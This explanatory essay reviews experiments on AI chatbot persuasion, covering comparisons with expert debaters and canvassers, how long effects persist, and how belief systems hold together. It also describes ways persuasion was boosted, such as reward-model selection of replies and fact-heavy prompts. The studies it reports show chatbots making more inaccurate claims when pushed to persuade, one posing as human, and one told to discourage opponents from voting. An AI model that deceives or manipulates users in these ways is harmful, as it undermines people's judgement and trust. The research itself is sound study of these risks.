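# Can AI persuade people into shared beliefs, and what would a machine-built belief system require?

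## What counts as persuading someone, and how it is measured

AI persuasion is the use of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to change what people think or do. Researchers measure it by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that chatbots were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversations. This raises the larger question of whether a machine could also bring people into a belief system, such as a religion or political ideology. A belief system is a set of linked beliefs, values and practices in which holding one makes the others more likely.

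A chatbot runs on a language model, which developers train to predict the next word across an enormous body of text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. Post-training then turns this raw model into an assistant, or tunes it for a goal such as persuasion. A prompt is the text the model receives before it replies, and it often includes instructions that the user never sees. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, wrote a prompt for an existing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition rate at public colleges. They instructed it to use an eighth-grade reading level, acknowledge the other person's emotions, build rapport by showing vulnerability, and answer objections before they came up.

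Suppose a woman rates the tuition policy 40 out of 100 before talking to that chatbot for ten minutes, and 55 afterwards. Her opinion on one issue has changed. If she then signs a petition, her behaviour has changed, which is a separate effect. If over some months she comes to see immigration, taxes, schooling and whom to trust as parts of one view of the world, and arranges some of her life around it, she has adopted a belief system. If thousands of people come to hold the same view, partly because the others hold it, the belief system is shared. Most experiments on chatbots concern single opinions, and a few concern behaviour.

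### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuading someone means changing what they think or do by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Simon (2026) makes much the same distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* and adds that people often confuse the two.

Philosophers have had trouble drawing this line exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts their accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each fails to handle some ordinary cases. Nagging, for example, is neither hidden nor deceptive, yet most people would call it manipulative. The definition above covers deceit and bypassed judgement but not open pressure. This is a real weakness, though a tolerable one when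 the persuader is a stranger's chatbot that the user can close.

When a surgeon tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, the statement is true and the patient can examine it, but the wording influences him in a way he may not notice. Some evidence suggests that fewer patients would agree to the operation if she said that 10% of patients die. She has to word the figure in some way, but that doesn't justify every choice of wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded train, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other but are still not entitled to shove a rival out of the door. The survival figure is still closer to persuasion than a one-sided selection of true facts is, because the patient can subtract to find the death rate, while someone given only selected facts has no way to work out what is missing. A chatbot instructed to argue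 one side makes such a selection in every message.

A persuasive effect of a given size can come from sound reasons, false claims or a false identity, and researchers have to read the transcripts to find out which. Chen and colleagues had one version of their chatbot present itself as a human and another as an AI. The difference in effect straight after the conversation was 0.00 points on a five-point scale. The lie did not make the chatbot more persuasive at that point, but it also could not be detected from the size of the effect.

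### From two averages to a persuasive effect

In the main experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100 and were then randomly assigned a conversation partner. Those assigned a persuader chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic.

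Researchers include a control group because people's survey answers change even when no one tries to persuade them. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) starts from the findings that people's answers to the same question vary a great deal over time and that trivial changes to a questionnaire shift them. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so these changes should affect both equally and cancel out when researchers subtract one group's average answer from the other's.

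Suppose the control group's average rises from 50 to 51, and the treated group's from 50 to 61. The persuasive effect is (61 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 10 percentage points (pp). If researchers survey both groups again a month later and the gap has fallen to 4 pp, persistence is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%.

How much of an effect persists can depend on how the outcome is measured. Chen and colleagues report that their tuition chatbot raised support by about 13 pp immediately and about 5 pp a month later, so about 38% of the effect persisted. Those figures count the share of people expressing any support for one statement. On the study's main measure, an average of three related questions on a five-point scale, the effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206, so 57% persisted. Both calculations use the same participants and conversations. About a third of the original participants skipped the follow-up. A persistence figure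 needs to be reported with its outcome measure, and so does a figure in percentage points, since a shift in the average rating and a shift in the share of supporters are different quantities.

An average also doesn't show how many people changed their views. An average effect of 10 pp could mean that everyone shifted by 10 points, or that one person in five shifted by 50 and the rest did not change. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also counted people who changed sides. Of those who opposed a stance at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. The paper describes this as converting opponents, though the change was on one item and was measured minutes later.

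Researchers need to measure behaviour separately from attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot about a real petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than a control group. Their attitudes also shifted, but across the experiment the effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated, so researchers cannot use the size of an opinion shift to predict how many people will act.

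Political scientists knew of a version of this gap before chatbots. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) describes evidence that American voters adopt their party leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when choosing a candidate.

### Belief systems and constraint

The standard account of how beliefs hang together comes from Converse's (1964) study of American voters, *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*. It defines a belief system as a configuration of ideas and attitudes that some form of "constraint" binds together. In its static form, constraint is how well an observer who knows one of a person's beliefs can predict the others. In Converse's example, someone who opposed expanding Social Security at the time was probably also against nationalising industries, federal aid to education and steeply progressive income tax. An ideology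 is a belief system about how society is and should be ordered, so a set of beliefs about the proper way to baptise people can be a belief system without being an ideology.

Converse measured how much constraint there was among people's opinions and found that most voters' opinions didn't form much of a system. He compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the public, using a coefficient that is 0 when two opinions are unrelated and 1 when they line up perfectly. Between pairs of domestic issues, the average was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public. Between domestic and foreign issues, it was 0.25 for the candidates and 0.11 for the public.

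The links have grown stronger since then, at least among people who follow politics. Zaller looked at 2008 survey data on the best-informed quarter of registered voters. Of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich, 84% also wanted few or no restrictions on abortion, compared with 27% of the others in that quarter.

Views on tax rates and abortion have no logical connection. Converse thought that logic explains little of why beliefs go together in general, and that social life explains most of it. In his account, a very small number of people combine ideas into wholes that seem coherent, and everyone else receives these as packages, learning which ideas go together but often not why. His best illustration is the Shakers, an American religious sect that required plain dress, celibacy and common property. They loved labour-saving devices and built a forerunner of the washing machine, though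 a visitor who knew the Amish would have expected them to shun machines.

Constraint also has a dynamic form, which is the one that matters for conversion. It concerns whether changing one belief requires a person to change others to fit. Someone who had really adopted a libertarian outlook from an article on railway subsidies should think differently about banks too.

Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, ran almost exactly that test. They gave people one of four published libertarian opinion pieces, on rail funding, a flat tax, veterans' healthcare or Wall Street, and then asked everyone about all four subjects. The readers came from two online panels and from a group of 2,181 political insiders, journalists and finance workers. The articles moved opinion on their own subjects by between 0.22 and 0.42 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures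 how widely answers spread). The average spillover onto the other three subjects was 1.4% of the direct effect, with a margin of error that included zero, and follow-up surveys ten days and a month later found no delayed adjustment. The insiders' opinions were much more consistent to begin with, yet they showed no clear spillover either.

This is the main reason not to read a shifted survey answer as a conversion. Another is how people form survey answers. Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, describe the theory in Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. According to that theory, people answer by averaging whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily. Fifteen minutes of arguments is therefore bound to weigh heavily in an answer given straight afterwards. Persistence figures show how much of the shift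 remains once the arguments are no longer recent.

The evidence against spillover is limited to a few subjects, and the people most easily persuaded by an article may be those whose beliefs were least connected to begin with. Coppock and Green also cite a counterexample, in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights shifted opinions on gay rights as well. In a conversation, a speaker can point out how the issues are connected, while an article presents its case only once.

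A small experiment in the same paper suggests that this might matter. Some respondents said they wanted both smaller government and more spending on education. A line of text in the online questionnaire pointed out the contradiction to a random half of them. That half then favoured less spending across five other areas, by 0.17 points on a scale from −1 to +1, and a larger repeat found 0.15. Coppock and Green suspect that politicians likewise hold consistent views because colleagues and commentators criticise them when they don't. A chatbot could point out contradictions just as easily as the questionnaire did.

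### Receiving a message and accepting it

Zaller's book also splits persuasion into steps. A person must first receive a message, meaning they are exposed to it and understand it, before they can accept or reject it. In Magazinnik's account of the model, people resist arguments that clash with their existing leanings only if they know enough to notice the clash. So people who follow politics closely hear the most messages and are best able to reject the ones that clash with their views, while those who would accept a message more readily often never hear it.

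Nearly every chatbot experiment pays people to sit through the conversation, and so skips the receiving step. Chen and colleagues measured that step by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for chatting with their bot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (fewer than one in a hundred) typed two or more statements to the chatbot.

A message's reach can matter more than its strength. The change in average opinion across a population is the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the average effect on them. A chatbot that moves its users by 10 percentage points (pp) but reaches only 2% of the public shifts the average by 0.2 pp, while a message that moves people by 0.5 pp and reaches 60% shifts it by 0.3 pp.

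Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. This comparison depends heavily on their assumption that the chatbot would keep all of its experimental effect in the real world while a video would keep only 1%, the lowest guess from a panel of 12 experts. With the panel's median guess of 14%, video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, making it cheaper than the chatbot.

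An organisation that has to advertise for conversations will therefore struggle to reach enough people. A company that runs a popular assistant doesn't have this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. The relevant calculation for that company is therefore the one that combines a small effect with wide reach. But this calculation treats each person separately. If people persuaded by a chatbot go on to persuade their neighbours, opinion can shift more than the calculation predicts, and none of these experiments measured whether they do.

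## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

A chatbot's reach matters more if each of its conversations also achieves more than a human persuader could in the same time. Until 2025 there was little evidence that they did. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers seven studies, found in a search up to May 2025, that compared a language model directly with human persuaders. Across 12 separate comparisons with 17,422 participants in total, the models and the humans were about equally persuasive on average. Because the studies used different rating scales, the researchers divided each gap between AI and humans by the standard deviation of answers in that study, with a small correction. On the resulting measure, Hedges' g, positive values favor the AI. The pooled value was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval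 (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from −0.05 to 0.09.

Results varied far more than chance would explain, and Hölbling and colleagues attribute about 76% of the variation to real differences between the studies. Five of the 12 comparisons used models older than GPT-4, and seven showed people a single written message that they couldn't reply to. Some researchers measured support for a policy, others asked how effective a vaccination message seemed, and one team counted answers to a quiz.

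It is harder to say which of these differences mattered. When Hölbling and colleagues tested the model, the format and the subject separately, none had a significant effect. Together, the three factors accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, and AI did about half a standard deviation better against humans in conversations than in single messages. But the combined analysis estimated six numbers from 12 data points, and it also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4. They warn that its results may only reflect quirks of these particular studies.

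One of the seven studies, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), had 900 people debate live for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person defended a randomly assigned side against GPT-4 or another participant, and some opponents received details such as the person's age, gender and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked them. The paper also expresses this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without the details, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over humans.

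The experiment was too small to settle whether personal information made GPT-4 persuasive. The original paper concluded that it did, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without the information was no longer significant (P = 0.07 instead of 0.04).

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid human persuaders for success, which addresses a common complaint that the humans in such comparisons have little reason to try hard. They also paid quiz takers for correct answers. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each, while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. They chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time with Claude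 and 59.9% with human persuaders. Some would have chosen that answer anyway, so their accuracy is more informative. People working alone got 70.2% of answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one, compared with 78.0% and 62.4% for human persuaders.

Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each later question, mainly because people grew more resistant when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, the rate at which they followed it fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Rejecting a human's false argument made no significant difference. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over humans, though Liu and colleagues had to compare it with the human persuaders from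 the earlier experiment. A belief system has to survive many encounters between its followers and its source, so the decline is as relevant here as the average lead.

None of these experiments used expert persuaders. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered the model Llama 3.1 405B in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five people rated each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on clarity and confidence, but about the same on convincingness and evidence. But the raters were spectators judging a contest, and a debater can win a contest without changing anyone's mind.

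### Four experiments against prepared humans

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited expert persuaders, offered large cash prizes and directly measured changes in opinion. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and registered their plans before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, a web application matched each participant live with an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control chat. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Persuaders argued for one of ten UK policy stances over two to ten turns, and participants could leave after the second turn. The control group also had a neutral chat with an AI, so chatting to a machine can't by itself explain the effects.

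The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told them all to persuade with information, which had worked best in earlier tests of many models. The human persuaders came from four groups, and AI outperformed each group.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | Recruited through the survey platform Prolific | 8.2 pp |
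| Tournament winners (87) | Got through a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters (56) | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers (19) | About 10,000 career conversations each (median), and a week to prepare the issues | 5.9 pp |

The expert persuaders had good reason to try, since they could compete for cash bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour. AI's total effect in the first two experiments was 13.9 percentage points. The elite debaters' effect was 4.6 points smaller, which is still about two-thirds of AI's. The gap widens to 6.0 points when the debaters are compared only with AI conversations from the same experiment.

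There is no sign that the group averages hide a few exceptional persuaders. After allowing for chance, persuaders within the same group differed by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 pp, and none outperformed the AI.

In 71% of human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on information. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on information, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 percentage points. Because the persuaders chose their own approach, this is not a proper test of storytelling against facts. But the result makes it less likely that humans did worse than AI simply because they used the wrong strategy.

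### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, 43 elite debaters returned and were given a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. In the first experiment, they had received no feedback on how persuasive they were. After coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 6.0 in the first experiment. The coaching may have helped, but comparing results across two experiments gives weaker evidence than comparing them within one.

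Without restrictions, the AI models replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In a separate condition, the researchers made the models wait about as long as a debater and write about as much.

The delay was easy to impose, but models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore set each model a new target every day, so that its average would end up matching the debaters':

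target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words.

The slowed AI averaged 55 words per message. It was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, which put it level with the coached debaters. Because participants got one version or the other at random, this is strong evidence that speed and length cause much of AI's advantage. The test changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects. The finding may also help explain why GPT-4 had no clear lead over humans in Salvi and colleagues' debates when it lacked personal details. Its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage, and the humans wrote more than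 it did.

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed and length matter because they let a persuader make more claims. They used an automated system to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

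The evidence for this second step is weaker, because nobody randomly varied the number of claims on its own. Slowing the AI also made people enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood, and both ratings fell by 6 to 7 points out of 100. Ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned fell further, by about 12 points, which is consistent with the number of claims mattering but doesn't rule out the other explanations. Outside researchers can rerun the statistics, but they can't recount the claims in most of the conversations, because the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, doesn't allow the transcripts to be shared.

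It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the claims themselves.

Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words like "absolutely" and "completely" at a higher rate than human persuaders did, and that this partly accounted for its lead. They suggested that the AI was persuasive because it sounded more certain. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues count against this explanation, because the AI used fewer of these words than humans and was still more persuasive.

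Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

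At 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, the AI made one about every 23 seconds. Participants could reject any claim but had little time to check it. This makes it harder to call all of the AI's influence persuasion in the strict sense, which requires reasons that people can inspect and reject.

### The donation experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment measured behaviour. Some of the same researchers had previously found that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. Here the team instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. It competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023.

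After a conversation of about ten minutes, each of the 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3p more on average, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The AI raised more than the canvassers partly because more people donated (by 6.0 percentage points) and partly because those who donated gave an average of 12.9p more.

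The money was real, but it was a small amount the researchers had just given the participants. The experiment didn't test whether people would agree to a monthly payment from their own bank account, which is a much bigger request.

The participants' accounts do little to explain the result. They rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about persuasive techniques, including whether their partner had stirred their emotions or led them to make specific plans. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who feel convinced may rate their partner highly on everything.

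### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants to a follow-up survey, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policy stances again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 14% of AI's effect and 5% of the humans' effect had therefore persisted, and AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

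The tuition chatbot built by Chen and colleagues kept 38% to 57% of its effect after one month, depending on the measure. That study used a different issue and questions, so the two results can't be combined to show how the effect fades over time, but most of the original effect could easily disappear within a year.

At the follow-up, AI had kept at least as large a share of its persuasive effect as humans had of theirs. AI's effect might have faded faster, because psychologists have generally found that attitudes fade faster when people form them without much thought, and a rapid stream of claims leaves little time to think. The lasting effect makes it less plausible that people had merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but people who had talked to AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to humans,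 and AI's lead remained in several checks for the effect of dropouts.

The results for donations were weaker. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, returning participants received another £1 and chose again how much to give to the charity. Although the earlier conversations had led people to give money, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

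Lasting change would probably require repeated conversations, and these experiments don't show whether the effects of those conversations add up. The quiz results are one reason to doubt that they would add up automatically, since people became less willing to follow Claude after catching it arguing for something false. But the quiz takers knew their partner might be misleading them, and most people who talk to an assistant every day don't expect that.

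### Strangers, text and single issues

AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, but everyone in them had volunteered for paid online studies. People who would never agree to such a conversation might respond differently. Most of them would also be hard to reach, as Chen and colleagues found when they advertised for conversations. A chatbot that argued covertly during ordinary use had much weaker effects.

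The chat interface may also have held back the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and also prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. These restrictions are important because speed and length turned out to matter so much. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send far more than 54 words at a time. The experiments show that AI beats experts who have to write every message from scratch, but the gap might be smaller under normal working conditions.

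Canvassers and debaters also usually speak aloud, but in the experiments they could not be heard or seen. This may have handicapped them less than expected, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. They did not test the effect of speech themselves.

The human persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to. A friend, a doctor or a priest can draw on a relationship and sometimes has years to persuade someone. AI's lead over strangers in a chat window is therefore little evidence of how it would compare with someone the listener already trusts.

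Each conversation concerned a single policy stance, which people rated using three questions, and the follow-up repeated those questions for each stance they had discussed. The ratings therefore can't show whether anyone rethought their wider politics, which is the biggest limitation for the question of belief systems. Coppock and Green checked for that kind of spillover after people read persuasive articles and found almost none, but nobody has yet run the same check on a conversation with 37 claims.

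## What makes a chatbot persuasive: tests on 19 models

The prompt that the AI models used against the debaters came from an earlier and larger set of experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for 707 stances on British political issues. Across three experiments, 42,357 people rated their agreement with a stance before and after talking to a chatbot. Some took part more than once, bringing the total to 76,977 participations. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could collect their fee after two turns.

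The researchers randomly varied which model each participant talked to, whether it had extra training in persuasion, which strategy its prompt specified, and whether it had information about the participant. Some participants instead read a single 200-word message. A message by GPT-4.5 shifted opinion by 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model shifted it by 3.6 points more.

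Some theories of communication predict this advantage because they hold that conversation is unusually persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage in an earlier, smaller study with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). A gap of three or four points is easy to miss without a very large sample, so the newer result is probably more reliable.

### Larger models

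A model's scale here means the amount of computation used in its initial training. To isolate the effect of scale, Hackenburg's team gave the same training in ordinary conversation to open models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Among these models, a tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 pp to the persuasive effect. Across all the models without special persuasion training, it added 1.59 pp.

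Persuasion rises by 1.59 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computation, or about half a point with each doubling. If the trend continued that far, a model with 100 times the computation of the largest ones tested would gain about 3.2 points.

Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, although outside estimates suggest that both are considerably larger. In a direct comparison, the March version also shifted opinion by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version. Those two versions are about the same size, so the difference must come mostly from OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI has not explained what it changed, which means that a company can make its assistant much more persuasive without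 outsiders knowing how it did so or whether it intended to.

### Training a chatbot to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues then tried to produce such a gain deliberately, using two versions of the open model Llama 3.1. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further to imitate good examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 pp, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

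Their second method added 2.32 pp to a baseline of 7.3. It used a reward model, a second AI that scores the chatbot's possible replies. It works like this:

1. The researchers collect conversations in which they know how much each participant's opinion changed. They used 56,283 of them.
2. They train the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, to read a conversation up to any point and predict how persuasive it will turn out to be.
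3. In a new conversation, the chatbot writes at least 12 alternative replies to each message from the participant. In the third experiment it wrote 20.
4. The reward model scores each reply in light of the conversation so far.
5. The participant sees only the reply with the highest score. When they answer, the chatbot writes a new set.

This method picks the best of several replies without changing the chatbot itself, so the gain depends on how much the replies differ. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. But when the replies are nearly the same, the standard deviation is tiny and the best reply is hardly better than a typical one. Models that companies had already post-trained tend to give more consistent replies, which may be why the method added only 0.63 pp to them on average.

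With a reward model, the smaller Llama, which has 8 billion parameters and can run on a good laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg's team warn that people with few resources could use this approach to promote radical political or religious ideologies, and that the safeguards on commercial models would not stop them. But the experiment doesn't quite show that a laptop is enough, because the reward model was a fine-tuned commercial model and its training data came from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Anyone copying the method would need substitutes for both.

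A smaller experiment got the opposite result for fine-tuning. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Fine-tuning a model on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added 0.03.

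The two experiments measured gains from different starting points. Dalmiere's team first trained their model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused instructions to be persuasive, and measured the gain from that version. Their participants also read texts instead of having conversations. GPT-4's texts had no more effect than neutral ones in this experiment, which is out of line with most other research and a reason to be cautious about the experiment's other results.

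### Prompting and personalization

Changing the prompt requires no training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. The simplest was an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible, and its average effect was 8.3 pp. An instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 pp. The effect of the next best prompt was 1.4 pp larger than that of the simplest.

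Some techniques that political scientists have developed for human campaigners did worse than the simple instruction. These included moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views at length before arguing. The results apply only to AI's use of these techniques. Deep canvassing may work better when a person does it, because being listened to by a human means more.

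Personalization had the smallest effect of the four levers. The researchers tried three methods, from adding a participant's initial opinion and reasons to the prompt, to training a reward model on details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalization added 0.43 pp, and no method added more than one point. This is far less than people feared after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica was accused of targeting voters by personality in 2016. The small effect also fits the corrected finding from Salvi and colleagues that giving GPT-4 personal details had no significant benefit. But a chatbot without a profile can still respond to what the person types, so the experiments measure only what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation.

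The changes that increased persuasion most also led models to make more fact-checkable claims. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other prompts. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30 pp larger persuasive effect. Neither these tests nor the later experiments with debaters varied the number of claims on its own.

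### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg's team used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. It scored 81% of them above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the AI's at 0.84. That is good agreement, but all the sampled messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the ratings may be less reliable for the models that did worst.

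The information prompt, which made models most persuasive, also made several of them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used this prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Reward models reduced the Llama models' accuracy by about two percentage points. The March version of GPT-4o was about 13 points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor.

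False claims don't seem to have made these models persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. It is more likely that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of reliable ones and starts making false claims.

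Models don't always trade accuracy for persuasiveness, since among the open models with identical chat training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A developer could in principle reward accuracy as well as persuasion, but someone who only wants to change minds has little reason to, at least when participants can't tell true claims from false ones.

To estimate what such a person could achieve, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose combination of AI model, training, prompt and personalization should be most persuasive. These shifted opinion by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, the shift was 26.1 points. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of these were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

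Those effects also fade. One month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers did not follow up on the most persuasive combinations, so it is unknown whether their larger effects last longer.

### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's views of presidential candidates. People know more about these candidates than about most policies, and have often already taken sides. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, focusing on policy or on the candidates' personal qualities. The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and factual, and to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and discourage opponents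 from voting.

The conversations shifted preferences by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale from Harris to Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Chatbots had more effect on people who had opposed the candidate the chatbot supported than on that candidate's existing supporters, whose preferences had less room to shift. About 34% of the effect remained after 41 days.

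Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland had larger effects, moving preferences by about 10 points, according to one referee's summary. In their replies to the referees, the researchers describe these effects as two to three times as large as the American effect in one place and ten times as large in another. A Massachusetts experiment on legalizing psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit shifts.

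Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. Later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are consistent with this, as AI's lead over humans was 7.0 pp among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 pp among those who knew more. If familiarity protects people, a new cause that nobody has heard of might meet less resistance than an established party, although it would have to get people's attention first.

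In Canada and Poland, Lin's team also told some chatbots to persuade without facts or evidence. These chatbots mostly told stories instead and were significantly less persuasive. The researchers argue that this result contradicts theories of politically motivated reasoning, which predict that people will disregard facts that conflict with their politics. In Poland, reducing personalization made no significant difference to persuasiveness.

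One referee objected to the prompt for the version without facts, which also banned "rationality" and "critical thinking" while still asking the chatbot to discuss the candidate's qualifications. These confusing instructions, rather than the missing facts, might have made the chatbot argue badly. The experiment therefore shows that this prompt weakened the chatbots, but it gives weaker evidence that facts had made them persuasive.

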